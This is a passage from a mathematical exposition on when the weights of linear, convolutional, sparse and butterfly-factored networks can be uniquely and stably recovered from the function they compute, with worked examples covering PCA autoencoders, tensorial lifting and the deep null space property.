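2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) · Σᵢ(σᵢ² − σₖ²) / (σ₁²σₖ²),

where i runs from 2 to k − 1. If the variances are k, k − 1, …, 1, this comes to 583 for ten hidden nodes and 6,173 for 20. Even these figures assume the best possible penalties, and choosing those requires knowing the variances in advance.

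They found a similar problem with nested dropout, which picks a random cut-off at each training step and switches off every hidden node after it. The first node is often the only one left on, so the error is lowest when it carries the first component. In a version that averages over the cut-offs, the condition number grows at least as fast as the square of k.

The rotation augmented gradient adds a small rotation of the hidden layer to each gradient step. This rotation turns the nodes towards the principal directions without affecting the reconstruction error. No loss function has this update as its gradient, so the choice of solution comes from the algorithm alone.

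On handwritten digits with 20 hidden nodes, the equal penalty never aligned the nodes with the components. Unequal penalties aligned them slowly, and the rotation update was faster. Bao and colleagues also tested the methods on synthetic data with 1,000 inputs. With large hidden layers, neither unequal penalties nor the averaged nested dropout came reasonably close to alignment within 50,000 passes through the data, even with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight. An analyst could easily miss this failure, because the reconstruction error hardly changes during the slow stage.

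### Later schemes, and networks that are not linear

Other training objectives can also favour some rotations over others. *Principal Bit Analysis* (2021) uses a loss that is lower when the variance is spread unevenly over the hidden nodes, and recovers the principal components when the eigenvalues are distinct. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) reconstructs the data from successively larger groups of nodes, which in the linear case gives the principal components in order. A penalty that only encourages orthogonal components does not guarantee their order.

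These results concern minima, which training may not reach. In *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026) studied very large autoencoders whose decoder is constrained to be the transpose of the encoder. They found regimes in which the starting weights can prevent training from reaching the PCA solution. Their proofs cover any fixed training time as the network grows, but not unlimited training of a network of fixed size.

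Extending the idea to nonlinear autoencoders takes more than a penalty. A nonlinear encoder can squeeze one hidden coordinate and stretch another while the decoder undoes both, so a node's variance no longer measures how much of the data it carries. *PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires distances in the hidden layer to match distances along the surface on which the data lie. In tests on two sets of synthetic images, one with four varying factors and one with five, a network with 16 hidden nodes estimated the number of factors correctly in every run. Without the distance requirement, the estimates averaged 12.8 and 14.4. These results show that the method can count the factors, but not that each node corresponds to one of them.

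*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) applies nested dropout to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a language model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. These features often vary between training runs. On artificial data with 100 known features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true features was 0.81 with nested dropout, compared with about 0.5 for three other methods. Agreement between two runs with nested dropout was still only 0.66. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, nested dropout made the order of the features more consistent than the other methods did, but the average similarity of the features themselves was lower, except among the earliest ones.

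Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that the features are ordered by frequency. The last step of the proof assumes that a minimiser uses this order. That is doubtful, since nested dropout measures squared error, and a rare feature with large values can reduce the error more than a common one with small values.

### What comes from the data and what comes from the penalty

All of these methods make the answer more reproducible, but the answer depends partly on the analyst's choices. Suppose someone builds a scalar network with weights (2, 3) and lets an analyst observe its inputs and outputs. With a very small L2 penalty, the analyst will get the same incorrect result on every run, with both weights very close to √6 in size. Penalising w₁² + 4w₂² instead would give weights close to 2√3 and √3 in size. The analyst could not determine which penalty to use from any amount of input and output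 data.

In the autoencoder, the principal directions come from the data. Anyone can compute them from XXᵀ without training a network, and the equal penalty only makes them recoverable from the decoder. The assignment of the first component to the first node comes instead from the order of the λᵢ, so swapping λ₁ and λ₂ would swap the components assigned to the two nodes.

Kunin and colleagues interpret the L2 penalty as a Bayesian prior belief that the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. All settings in a fibre explain the data equally well, so their relative probabilities are the same after seeing the data as they were under the prior. Lindsey and Menon regard the balanced weights as the simplest description of the end-to-end map, and compare the penalty to Occam's razor. Simplicity is a sensible reason to choose a description, but it isn't evidence that whatever produced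 the data has balanced layers.

### What training conserves

Without a penalty, the starting weights determine which solution training reaches. The analysis is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. In the scalar network, let g be the derivative of the training error with respect to the product w₂w₁. Then w₁ changes at rate −gw₂ and w₂ at rate −gw₁. Both w₁² and w₂² therefore change at rate −2gw₁w₂, so their difference w₂² − w₁² stays constant during training.

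This constant selects a point on the fibre. If training starts at (0, √5), the difference is 5, and the only points with product 6 and difference 5 are (2, 3) and (−2, −3). Gradient flow ends at (2, 3). If it starts at (0.1, 0.2), the difference is 0.03, and it ends at about (2.446, 2.453), very close to the balanced solution. Small starting weights generally lead close to the balanced solution, because making them ten times smaller makes the conserved difference 100 times smaller, while the final weights must stay about as large to fit the data.

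For fully connected layers the conserved quantity is the matrix

Δₗ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ,

which is zero when the layers are balanced. In the 10-10-10 network, this symmetric matrix contains 55 independent numbers. Fixing them all still leaves 45 of the fibre's 100 dimensions free.

The starting weights also determine which rotation of the hidden layer training reaches, but they do so arbitrarily. If we rotate the hidden layer of the starting network, gradient flow follows the rotated path to the rotated solution. Random starting weights drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero are equally likely in every rotation, so no direction in the hidden layer is favoured across runs.

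Practical training does not conserve Δₗ exactly. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives that, under weight decay of strength λ, the imbalance decays as e^(−2λt), where t is training time. Finite steps also change the imbalance. In the scalar network, a gradient step of size η multiplies w₂² − w₁² by 1 − η²g², which brings the weights closer to balance unless the step is very large. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this as a systematic drift towards flatter minima.

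### When the function's path depends on its weights

Two networks that compute the same function may learn differently from then on. Under gradient flow, the end-to-end map changes at a rate of −K times the gradient of the error with respect to that map. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, where J contains the derivatives of the map's entries with respect to the weights. In the scalar network K is w₁² + w₂², which equals

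√((w₂² − w₁²)² + 4(w₂w₁)²).

Knowing the product and the conserved difference is therefore enough to predict how the function will change, even without knowing the weights.

*The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Achour, Kohn and Rauhut, 2026) shows when the same is true of larger networks. In fully connected networks, it is true if the layers are balanced, because the remaining solutions differ only by rotations and reflections, which do not affect K. Otherwise it is generally false.

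Their counterexample is a 2×2 network that returns its input. One version sends x₁ through the first hidden node with weights 1 and 1, and x₂ through the second with weights ½ and 2. The other version keeps each node's weights but sends x₂ through the first node and x₁ through the second. Both have the same Δ, with diagonal entries 0 and 15/4. But when reducing the error requires changing the map's entry from x₁ to the first output, that entry changes at a relative speed of 1² + 1² = 2 in the first version and (½)² + 2² = 4.25 in the second.

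Convolutional layers have much less freedom. Gradient flow conserves one number for each pair of neighbouring filters, δₗ = ‖wₗ₊₁‖² − ‖wₗ‖², the difference of their squared lengths. For one-dimensional signals, Achour and colleagues prove that K depends only on the function and these numbers, whether or not the weights are balanced. The proof assumes that the stride, the number of positions a filter moves between successive outputs, is greater than one in every layer except possibly the last. For images and other signals with more dimensions, the result holds for any strides if every filter extends in at least two dimensions. Both cases exclude a small set of functions, the singular points of the function space.

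This is because these architectures determine the filters up to scale and, in some cases, the order of the layers, for every non-exceptional function. The δₗ then fix the scales up to sign, and neither the signs nor the order affects K. With a stride of one, the filters can be ambiguous. For example, filters of lengths three and two can produce the end-to-end filter (0, 1, 1, 0) in three ways, even if both must have the same Euclidean norm. Gradient flow would initially correct an error in the first entry of the end-to-end filter twice as fast from one of these solutions as from the other two.

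## When does a fixed layer structure make the factors unique?

A convolutional layer has little freedom because a few numbers determine its whole weight matrix. In the small network from the first section, the filter (a, b) gives a first factor with rows (a, b, 0) and (0, a, b). Multiplying this factor by an invertible Q almost always breaks the pattern. Whether rescaling is the only freedom left depends on the structure of the layers.

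### A general model of structured layers

Malgouyres and Landsberg write a structured network with k layers as the product

M₁(h₁)M₂(h₂) ⋯ Mₖ(hₖ).

Each hₗ is a list of S parameters, and Mₗ is a fixed linear rule that turns this list into the matrix of layer l. Layer numbers start at the output, so Mₖ(hₖ) acts on the input first. In a fully connected layer, the rule puts each parameter in its own position in the matrix. In a convolutional layer, it copies each parameter to several positions, and in a sparse layer, it leaves some positions at zero. The rule for the input layer can also include the training inputs, and the product of the layer matrices is then the matrix of the network's outputs on the training data.

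Because the rules are linear, multiplying each hₗ by a number λₗ leaves the product unchanged if λ₁λ₂ ⋯ λₖ = 1. Malgouyres and Landsberg treat settings that differ only by these scale factors as equivalent, and call the parameters identifiable if all settings with the same product are equivalent. They leave out settings in which a whole layer is zero.

### The tensorial lifting

As we saw in the first section, every entry of the end-to-end map is a sum of terms with one parameter from each layer:

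entry = Σ c(i₁, …, iₖ) · h₁[i₁] · h₂[i₂] ⋯ hₖ[iₖ],

where the sum runs over all ways to choose one parameter from each layer. The coefficients c depend on the rules but not on the values of the parameters.

There are Sᵏ such products of parameters. We can arrange them in a table P(h) with k indices, one for each layer. A table of this kind is a tensor, and a tensor whose entries are all products of one number from each of k lists has rank one (or zero, if one of the lists is zero). For two layers, P(h) is an ordinary matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Every entry of the end-to-end map is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of P(h), so

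M₁(h₁)M₂(h₂) ⋯ Mₖ(hₖ) = A P(h)

for some linear operator A. Malgouyres and Landsberg call A the lifting operator and this equation the tensorial lifting. The two-layer version was already a standard tool for problems such as blind deconvolution, where one tries to recover both a signal and the filter that blurred it.

This form is useful because P is the same for all networks with the same k and S. As Malgouyres and Landsberg noted in a 2018 talk, changing the rules M₁, …, Mₖ changes only A. To find a column of A, we can set one parameter in each layer to 1 and all the others to 0. P(h) then has a single non-zero entry, and the end-to-end map is the column for that entry. Finding all of A this way takes 64 runs for three layers of four parameters each, but a trillion for six layers of 100.

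The step from h to P(h) loses only scale. If we start at any non-zero entry of P(h) and vary only one layer's index, the S entries we get are a multiple of that layer's parameters. Any further ambiguity must therefore come from A.

### Two filters, worked through

The small filter network has two layers with two parameters each. Its end-to-end map is (ac, ad + bc, bd), and P(h) is the 2×2 matrix with rows (ac, ad) and (bc, bd). The operator A keeps the two diagonal entries and adds the two off-diagonal entries. Its kernel, the set of matrices it sends to zero, therefore consists of the matrices with rows (0, t) and (−t, 0).

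For t = 1, this matrix is the difference of two rank-one matrices. The first has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and is P(h) for the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and is P(h) for the same filters in the opposite order. Both orders give the map (0, 1, 0), but no rescaling turns one into the other, so the filters cannot be uniquely recovered from the map.

The kernel also gives the solutions for every other map. If a second setting has the same map as the first, its P matrix must have rows (ac, ad + t) and (bc − t, bd) for some t. This matrix can only come from a pair of filters if its determinant is zero:

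ac·bd − (ad + t)(bc − t) = t(t − (bc − ad)) = 0.

Taking t = 0 gives the original solution, and taking t = bc − ad exchanges ad with bc, which swaps the two filters. These are the two solutions we found earlier for the map (1, 3, 2). They coincide only if one filter is a multiple of the other.

Now move the second filter's weights two positions apart. The first layer slides (a, b) along four inputs to produce three numbers, and the second layer combines the first and third of these with weights c and d. The end-to-end map becomes

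(ac, bc, ad, bd).

Each product now has its own position, so A only rearranges the four entries of P(h). It is therefore injective: different matrices give different maps. For example, the map (1, 1, 2, 2) gives a P(h) with rows (1, 2) and (1, 2). Its columns are multiples of (1, 1) and its rows are multiples of (1, 2), so up to scale the first filter must be (1, 1) and the second must have weights (1, 2), with no ambiguity about their order.

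In exchange, the spaced network can represent fewer of the maps of its size. The product of the outer entries, ac·bd, must equal the product of the inner entries, bc·ad, so no choice of filters gives (1, 1, 2, 3).

Malgouyres and Landsberg give a similar example in which the first filter has weights at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the second has weights at positions 1 and 10. The combined filter contains two copies of the first filter that don't overlap, and the relative size of the copies determines the second filter.

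### The exact criterion

Two settings h and g compute the same function when A P(h) = A P(g), that is, when A(P(h) − P(g)) = 0. They are equivalent when P(h) = P(g). Malgouyres and Landsberg therefore conclude that the parameters are identifiable if and only if the kernel of A contains no nonzero difference P(h) − P(g), where h and g are any settings that the analyst allows.

An injective A always satisfies this condition. A non-injective A also satisfies it if no nonzero tensor in its kernel is a difference of two admissible rank-one tensors.

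Restricting the parameters, for example to non-negative or sparse values, leaves fewer differences to avoid and can make the solution unique. Suppose we allow only filters with ad ≥ bc in the adjacent-filter network. Swapping the filters exchanges ad and bc, so only one of the two solutions satisfies the condition, unless they coincide. Malgouyres and Landsberg suggest such conventions to remove ambiguities in the order of nodes. The unique solution then partly reflects the analyst's choice, as it does with a penalty on the weights.

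When every weight is a separate parameter, the criterion can fail because two paths through the network can lead from the same input to the same output. If every weight on one path is 1 and every other weight is 0, the network copies that input to that output and does nothing else. Using the other path instead gives the same function with different weights. Every fully connected network with at least two nodes in some hidden layer contains such a pair of paths.

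The criterion is generally hard to check because the differences of rank-one tensors form a curved set in a space of Sᵏ dimensions. Malgouyres and Landsberg mention numerical algebraic geometry as an option for fairly small cases. They also prove two weaker conditions that depend only on the rank of A.

### What the rank can tell us

With three layers of four parameters each, the tensors have 4³ = 64 entries. A setting has 12 parameters, but rescaling the layers by three factors that multiply to 1 leaves the tensor unchanged. This removes two degrees of freedom, so the rank-one tensors form a 10-dimensional set. The differences between two such tensors form a set of twice that dimension, 20. For k layers of S parameters each, the set of differences has dimension 2k(S − 1) + 2 when k is at least 3. With two layers, different pairs of rank-one matrices can have the same difference, and the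 dimension is only 4(S − 1).

The kernel of A has dimension 64 minus the rank of A. For comparison, a plane and a line through the origin of ordinary space normally meet only at the origin, because 2 + 1 does not exceed 3, while two planes through the origin always share at least a line. Similarly, if A has rank 20 or more, its kernel has at most 44 dimensions, and 44 + 20 does not exceed 64. Malgouyres and Landsberg prove that for almost every A with rank at least 20, the kernel meets the set of differences only at zero, so the parameters are identifiable.

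For the two-filter network, the threshold is 4(2 − 1) = 4. The adjacent version has rank 3 and the spaced version has rank 4.

A network with 12 parameters needs a rank of 20 because the theorem rules out every possible pair of settings, and a pair has twice as many parameters. Compressed sensing, which recovers sparse vectors from a small number of linear measurements, is the one-layer case and has the same doubling. Almost every measurement matrix of rank at least 2s determines every vector with at most s non-zero entries.

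If the rank is below 2S, which is 8 in this example, the parameters cannot be identifiable. This can be shown by comparing two networks. In one, the second and third layers each have a 1 as their first parameter and zeros elsewhere, and the first layer's parameters are a list u. In the other, the second and third layers each have the 1 as their second parameter instead, and the first layer's parameters are a list v. Requiring both networks to have the same end-to-end map gives linear equations in the eight numbers in u and v. With a rank below 8, there are fewer independent equations than unknowns, so some non-zero choice of u and v solves them and gives two different tensors with the same map.

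The rank of the lifting operator A is at most the number of entries in the end-to-end map. A fully connected network with three layers and two nodes at every stage has four weights per layer and a 2×2 map, so its lifting operator has rank at most 4, below the minimum of 8. A network with 12 parameters would need a map with at least 20 entries to reach a rank of 20.

For ranks from 8 to 19, it is not known whether the factors are unique. Malgouyres and Landsberg expect that they are not, and state that they never are when the parameters can be complex numbers. With real parameters, a second solution may not exist, just as z² + 1 has no real linear factors.

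### Measuring the rank, and why a high rank is not a proof

A random test finds the rank of A without constructing the tensor. It draws all the parameters from a normal distribution, computes the end-to-end map, and writes the map's entries as a list. It repeats this with new parameters, counting after each draw how many of the lists are linearly independent. Malgouyres and Landsberg prove that, with probability one, the count rises by one at each draw until it equals the rank of A, and then stays there. The count stops at 3 for the adjacent filters and at 4 for the spaced filters. The test applies A only to rank-one tensors, which is enough because their linear combinations make up the whole tensor space.

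A high rank is harder to interpret because the theorem holds for "almost every" A. An operator with random entries would satisfy it with probability one, but the lifting operator of a real architecture is far from random. If the rules only copy parameters into positions in a matrix, every entry of A is zero or one. There are only finitely many such operators of any given size, and a finite set has measure zero, so the theorem would still be true if its conclusion failed for all of them.

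This can happen, for example, with three filters of four weights each. The first filter has its weights at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the second at 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the third at 0, 16, 32 and 48. Convolution multiplies the weights and adds their positions, so each product of one weight per filter has its own position between 0 and 63. A is therefore injective with rank 64.

If we move the last weight of the third filter from 48 to 47, position 47 receives two products, one from the weights at 3, 12 and 32 and one from the weights at 0, 0 and 47. All the other products remain separate, so the rank is 63, far above the threshold of 20. Yet the network is no longer identifiable, because either of these two combinations can shift a signal by 47 positions when every other weight is zero.

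The kernel in this example is a single line in a 64-dimensional space. Almost any other line would contain no non-zero differences of rank-one tensors, but this one consists entirely of such differences. Uniqueness fails only for unusual weight settings. If all 12 weights are non-zero, a second solution would have to differ from P(h) in exactly two entries, so it could not have rank one.

### Sparse layers with several hidden nodes

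Allowing one scale factor per layer suits a chain of filters, but it is too strict for layers with several nodes. For example, suppose two inputs each feed their own hidden node, and both nodes feed one output. With first-layer weights a₁ and a₂ and second-layer weights b₁ and b₂, the end-to-end map is (a₁b₁, a₂b₂). Doubling a₁ and halving b₁ doesn't change the map, but it isn't a rescaling of whole layers because a₂ and b₂ stay the same. The network therefore fails the definition above, even though rescaling individual nodes is harmless.

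In *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization*, Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) study products W₂W₁ in which both factors are sparse. They consider the factors unique if any other valid pair differs only by one scale factor per hidden node and a reordering of the nodes. The support of a factor is the set of positions where it may be non-zero.

They also use a lifting, but arrange it by hidden node. Each node contributes the product of its outgoing weights, a column of W₂, and its incoming weights, a row of W₁. This contribution is a rank-one matrix, and the end-to-end map is the sum of all the contributions. A non-zero contribution determines the node's weights up to scale, so the problem is to split the sum into its parts. The supports help because a node's contribution can be non-zero only in a rectangle, whose rows are the outputs that the node feeds and whose columns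 are the inputs that it reads. (These rows and columns do not have to be adjacent.)

If the rectangles do not overlap, we can read each contribution directly from the map. Zheng and colleagues prove that for fixed supports this is the only case in which the split is unique for every choice of weights. If two rectangles overlap, two hidden nodes connect the same input to the same output, which is the two-path problem again. For example, if the map has the value 6 at a shared entry and the two nodes contribute nothing elsewhere, one node could supply 6 and the other 0, or one could supply 5 and the other 1.

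Recovery can still be possible with overlapping rectangles when all the permitted weights are non-zero. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a 4×4 map and three hidden nodes, here called A, B and C. The letters in the table show which nodes can contribute to each entry.

| Output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 1 (B) | 2 (B) | 0 |
| y₂ | 1 (A) | 2 (A, B) | 2 (B) | 0 |
| y₃ | 2 (A) | 6 (A, B, C) | 5 (B, C) | 6 (C) |
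| y₄ | 3 (A) | 5 (A, C) | 2 (C) | 4 (C) |

An entry with one letter belongs entirely to that node, and we can work out the rest from there.

1. B's contribution to y₁ is (1, 2) on the inputs x₂ and x₃, and its contribution to y₂ is (?, 2). The rows of a rank-one matrix are proportional, so the missing number is 1.
2. The entry for y₂ and x₂ is 2, so A must supply the other 1. A's row for y₂ is then (1, 1), which makes its rows for y₃ and y₄ (2, 2) and (3, 3).
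3. On x₃ and x₄, C contributes (?, 6) to y₃ and (2, 4) to y₄, so the missing number is 3. B must supply the other 2 of the 5 at y₃ and x₃, which makes B's row for y₃ (1, 2).
4. In the x₂ column, C supplies whatever remains, which is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 for y₃ and 5 − 3 = 2 for y₄.

Every step has only one possible result, so the three contributions are unique. A support is called closable if this procedure can always fill every gap. Zheng and colleagues prove that closable supports determine the factors, up to scaling and reordering the nodes, whenever all permitted weights are non-zero. The condition on the weights matters because the proportionality steps divide by known entries, and the procedure may be unable to continue if one of those entries is zero.

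The solution can still be unique when the procedure gets stuck. Suppose node A reads x₁ and x₂, node B reads x₂ and x₃, and both feed two outputs. Let the map have rows (1, 3, 1) and (2, 4, 1). Only A reads x₁, so A's outgoing weights are proportional to the x₁ column, (1, 2). Likewise, B's are proportional to the x₃ column, (1, 1). Both nodes contribute to every entry in the x₂ column, so the procedure has no starting point there. But that column, (3, 4), must be a combination of (1, 2) and (1, 1), and the only one that works is (1, 2) + 2(1, 1), so the solution is unique.

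If both nodes had outgoing weights proportional to (1, 2), an x₂ column of (3, 6) could come from A, B, or any mixture of the two. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that two nodes with proportional outgoing weights, or proportional incoming weights, must have disjoint rectangles for the solution to be unique. Whether the weights can be recovered therefore depends on their values as well as their supports.

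### When the positions of the zeros are unknown

An analyst may know how many weights are non-zero but not which ones. The problem is simplest when one factor is known. Suppose we know W₂, and W₁ has at most s non-zero weights in total. Zheng and colleagues prove that we can recover every such W₁ exactly when every set of 2s columns of W₂ is linearly independent.

For example, let three hidden nodes have the outgoing weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two of these are linearly independent, so we can always recover a W₁ with a single non-zero weight. If W₁ can have up to two non-zero weights, recovery can fail, because an input that affects both outputs equally might act through the third node alone or through the first two together.

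When both factors are unknown, the analyst must find the supports and then the weights. Zheng and colleagues treat these as separate problems and conclude that common sparsity limits, such as a maximum number of non-zero weights per column, are too loose to guarantee a unique solution for all settings. Uniqueness can still hold for particular matrices, notably the Fourier transform.

### Butterfly factors and the Fourier transform

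The discrete Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal into N frequency components. Its matrix has no zeros, so applying it directly takes about N² multiplications. When N is a power of two, the fast Fourier transform applies log₂ N sparse matrices in turn, called butterfly factors, each with two non-zero entries in every row and column. For N = 1,024, ten butterfly factors with 20,480 non-zero entries in total replace a matrix with 1,048,576.

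For N = 4 there are two factors. The hidden nodes compute

z₁ = x₁ + x₃, z₂ = x₁ − x₃, z₃ = x₂ + x₄, z₄ = x₂ − x₄,

and the outputs are

y₁ = z₁ + z₃, y₂ = z₂ − iz₄, y₃ = z₁ − z₃, y₄ = z₂ + iz₄,

where i is the square root of −1. Exactly one path connects each input to each output. For instance, x₁ reaches y₂ only through z₂. The rectangles of the four nodes therefore cover the 4×4 matrix without overlapping.

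| Node | Inputs | Outputs | Block of the Fourier matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | x₁, x₃ | y₁, y₃ | (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| z₂ | x₁, x₃ | y₂, y₄ | (1, −1), (1, −1) |
| z₃ | x₂, x₄ | y₁, y₃ | (1, 1), (−1, −1) |
| z₄ | x₂, x₄ | y₂, y₄ | (−i, i), (i, −i) |

Each block has rank one, so it determines its node's weights up to scale. In the last block, for example, the incoming weights are (1, −1) and the outgoing weights are (−i, i). The only remaining freedom is one scale factor for each of the four nodes. In a fully connected network of the same size, the weights would be determined only up to an invertible 4×4 matrix Q.

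Malgouyres and Landsberg mention an earlier proof that the factorisation behind the fast Fourier transform is unique. A companion paper to the two-layer work, *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2021), shows how to recover any number of butterfly factors from their product, even when the product is not a Fourier matrix. The method repeatedly splits a matrix into two factors.

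For N = 8, we can first treat the two factors nearest the input as one. Each of the eight hidden nodes then reads four inputs and feeds two outputs, and their rectangles cover the 8×8 matrix without overlapping. A singular value decomposition of each rectangle gives the node's weights. Those weights give us the factor nearest the output and the product of the other two, which consists of two separate 4×4 blocks. We can then factor each block in the same way as the four-point transform.

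The factorization doesn't use gradient descent, so it can't stop at a poor solution. It takes about as many steps as multiplying one vector by the original matrix, and each later multiplication using the factors takes on the order of N log N steps. The recovery guarantee assumes that the matrix is an exact product of butterfly factors.

For the four-point Fourier transform, we can also recover the supports. If we know only that there are four hidden nodes, each connected to at most two inputs and two outputs, then each node contributes to at most four of the matrix's 16 entries. Since none of these entries is zero, the four contributions must cover the matrix without overlapping, and each must be a two-by-two block of rank one. Of the 36 ways to choose two rows and two columns, only the four in the table give such a block. The connections and the weights are therefore both unique, up to the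 order and scale of the nodes. Zheng and colleagues report that their conditions for identifying the supports hold for sparse factorisations of the Fourier transform and of standard cosine and sine transforms.

The Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, also has a butterfly factorisation, but the supports of the factors are harder to identify. The 4×4 version has rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Any two rows agree in two columns and have opposite signs in the other two, so every pair of rows contains two blocks of rank one. We can pair the first row with any of the other three, and each pairing covers the matrix with rank-one blocks in a different way. This gives three different networks that compute the same function with equally sparse layers, so the weights are unique only once the supports are specified.

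*Butterfly factorization with error guarantees* (2024) extends the method to approximate factorisation, again by reducing the problem to two factors with fixed supports. It relies on supports for which the two-factor problem is tractable, but a tractable problem can have more than one solution. For example, if two hidden nodes have the same two inputs and the same two outputs, their rectangles coincide, and the map determines only the sum of their contributions. A singular value decomposition easily finds two contributions with the right sum, but any invertible 2×2 matrix Q can mix the two nodes without changing that sum, as in a fully connected network.

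## How far can the factors move when the fit is imperfect?

The uniqueness theorems compare networks with exactly the same end-to-end map. Trained networks almost never meet this condition, and when two maps differ slightly, their factors can differ much more. For example, a network with two adjacent filters, (a, b) and (c, d), has the map (ac, ad + bc, bd), which determines the filters up to scale under the convention ad ≥ bc. If both filters are (1, 1), the map is (1, 2, 1). Changing the filters to (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1) gives (1, 2, 0.99), so two weights change by 0.1 but the map changes by only 0.01. Changing them to (1, 0.99) and (1, 1.01) gives (1, 2, 0.9999), so the same weights change by 0.01 and the map by 0.0001. The ratio of weight change to map change is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, and it grows without limit as the changes get smaller. An analyst whose fit is accurate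 to 0.01 can't tell whether the two filters are equal or differ by 20 per cent, although an exact fit would distinguish these cases.

Stable recovery rules this out, because it bounds the distance between two parameter settings h and g by C(δ + η), where δ and η measure how far their outputs are from the matrix Y of desired outputs. (All errors here are square roots of sums of squared entries.)

In Malgouyres and Landsberg's bound, h and g can be the results of two training runs, or g can be the true parameters behind the data, in which case η is the size of the noise. The bound does not depend on how h and g were found, so it also covers training with a penalty or with dropout, which minimise something other than the plain error, provided that the plain error ends up small.

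Noise that no network of the given architecture can fit counts towards both δ and η, which can make the bound needlessly loose. An analyst who has both networks can avoid this by using the outputs of g as the target Y. Then η is zero, and δ is the difference between the two networks' outputs.

### A distance that ignores scale

The distance between two settings must be zero when they differ only by scale factors on the layers. Rescaling both settings in every possible way and taking the smallest difference meets this requirement, but it also gives zero whenever the settings share a layer, even if the networks compute different functions. Suppose one network has the filters (1, 1) and (1, 2), and another has (1, 1) and (1, 5). If we multiply the first filter of each by 1,000 and divide the second by 1,000, the first filters still agree and the second filters differ by only 0.003. Larger factors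 bring the difference as close to zero as we like.

We could instead measure the worst case, which is how far a rescaled version of one setting can be from the nearest rescaled version of the other. That distance is infinite for almost every pair of settings, because large scale factors also magnify the differences between them.

Malgouyres and Landsberg solve the problem by comparing only balanced versions, in which the largest absolute weight is the same in every layer. Balancing fixes the size of each scale factor and leaves only its sign free, so each setting has finitely many balanced versions. The distance is the smallest difference between a balanced version of h and one of g. In the example, the balanced filters are (1.41, 1.41) and (0.71, 1.41) for the first network, and (2.24, 2.24) and (0.45, 2.24) for the second. The distance between the two networks is about 1.45.

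This distance depends on the order of the hidden nodes, so two networks with the same nodes in a different order are a nonzero distance apart, even though an analyst could interpret them equally well. An architecture that allows such reordering has no stability bound unless the analyst adopts a convention that picks one order.

### Why the kernel must not be tangent

Identifiability requires only that no non-zero difference P(h) − P(g) between two tensors of parameter products lies in the kernel of the lifting operator A. Stability also requires these differences to stay away from the kernel.

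A parabola shows how this can fail. The curve y = x² meets the horizontal axis only at the origin, but it is tangent to the axis there. The point (0.1, 0.01) on the curve is 0.01 from the axis but about 0.1 from the origin. The line y = x also meets the axis only at the origin, but at an angle, so a point on the line that is close to the axis must be comparably close to the origin.

In the adjacent-filter network, the kernel consists of the matrices with rows (0, t) and (−t, 0). Changing the filters from (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1) changes P by the matrix with rows (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.01). This matrix is not in the kernel, but its angle to the kernel is only about 4°. If the filters change to (1, 0.99) and (1, 1.01) instead, the angle is 0.4°.

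The deep null space property of Malgouyres and Landsberg excludes this kind of contact. It holds with constants γ and ρ if

‖T‖ ≤ γ‖T − N‖

for every N in the kernel and every difference T = P(h) − P(g) of permitted settings with ‖AT‖ ≤ ρ. The right-hand side is smallest when N is the point of the kernel nearest to T. Since the distance to that point is ‖T‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between T and the kernel, the condition amounts to sin θ ≥ 1/γ. With γ = 2, for example, the angle must be at least 30°. If the kernel contains only zero, the property holds with γ = 1 and any ρ. The limit ρ leaves out pairs of settings with very different maps, which cannot both be good fits.

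No γ works for the adjacent filters, because the angle approaches zero as the two filters merge. But if the analyst knows that ad − bc is at least, say, 0.5 and that the products of the weights stay below some fixed size, the filters cannot merge and a finite γ exists.

### The one-layer case

With one layer, P(h) is the list of parameters and A is an ordinary measurement matrix. If the list has at most s non-zero entries, the difference of two such lists has at most 2s. The deep null space property then reduces to the null space property of compressed sensing, under which no vector in the kernel can have nearly all its length in 2s entries. The limit ρ has no effect, because we can shrink T and N together without changing the ratio of their lengths.

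For example, suppose we measure x₁ + x₂ and 0.01x₂ + x₃, and know that only one of the three parameters is non-zero. The kernel is spanned by (1, −1, 0.01), whose third entry is nearly zero. The parameters (1, 0, 0) give the measurements (1, 0), and (0, 1, 0) give (1, 0.01). Exact measurements always determine the parameters, but an error of 0.01 can make us choose the wrong parameter as the non-zero one. The smallest possible γ is about 141.

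That constant is poor, but it is finite. The differences of sparse lists form flat pieces, such as lines and planes through the origin, and a flat piece that meets the kernel only at the origin does so at a positive angle. With one layer and a sparsity limit, uniqueness therefore guarantees some stability. With two or more layers, the products of parameters make the set of differences curved, so it can be tangent to the kernel.

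### From output error to parameter error

The proof that the deep null space property is sufficient first bounds the difference between the tensors P(h) and P(g), then the difference between the parameters.

Both networks' outputs are close to Y, so they differ by at most δ + η. If T = P(h) − P(g), this means ‖AT‖ ≤ δ + η. We split T into a part in the kernel of A and a part perpendicular to the kernel. A sends the kernel part to zero and multiplies the length of the perpendicular part by at least σ, the smallest non-zero singular value of A, so the perpendicular part has length at most (δ + η)/σ.

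This leaves the kernel part free. Malgouyres and Landsberg picture a cylinder around P(g) that is narrow but extends indefinitely in the directions of the kernel, and P(h) could be anywhere inside it. The deep null space property rules out the distant parts of the cylinder. As long as δ + η ≤ ρ, the whole of T is at most γ times as long as its perpendicular part, so

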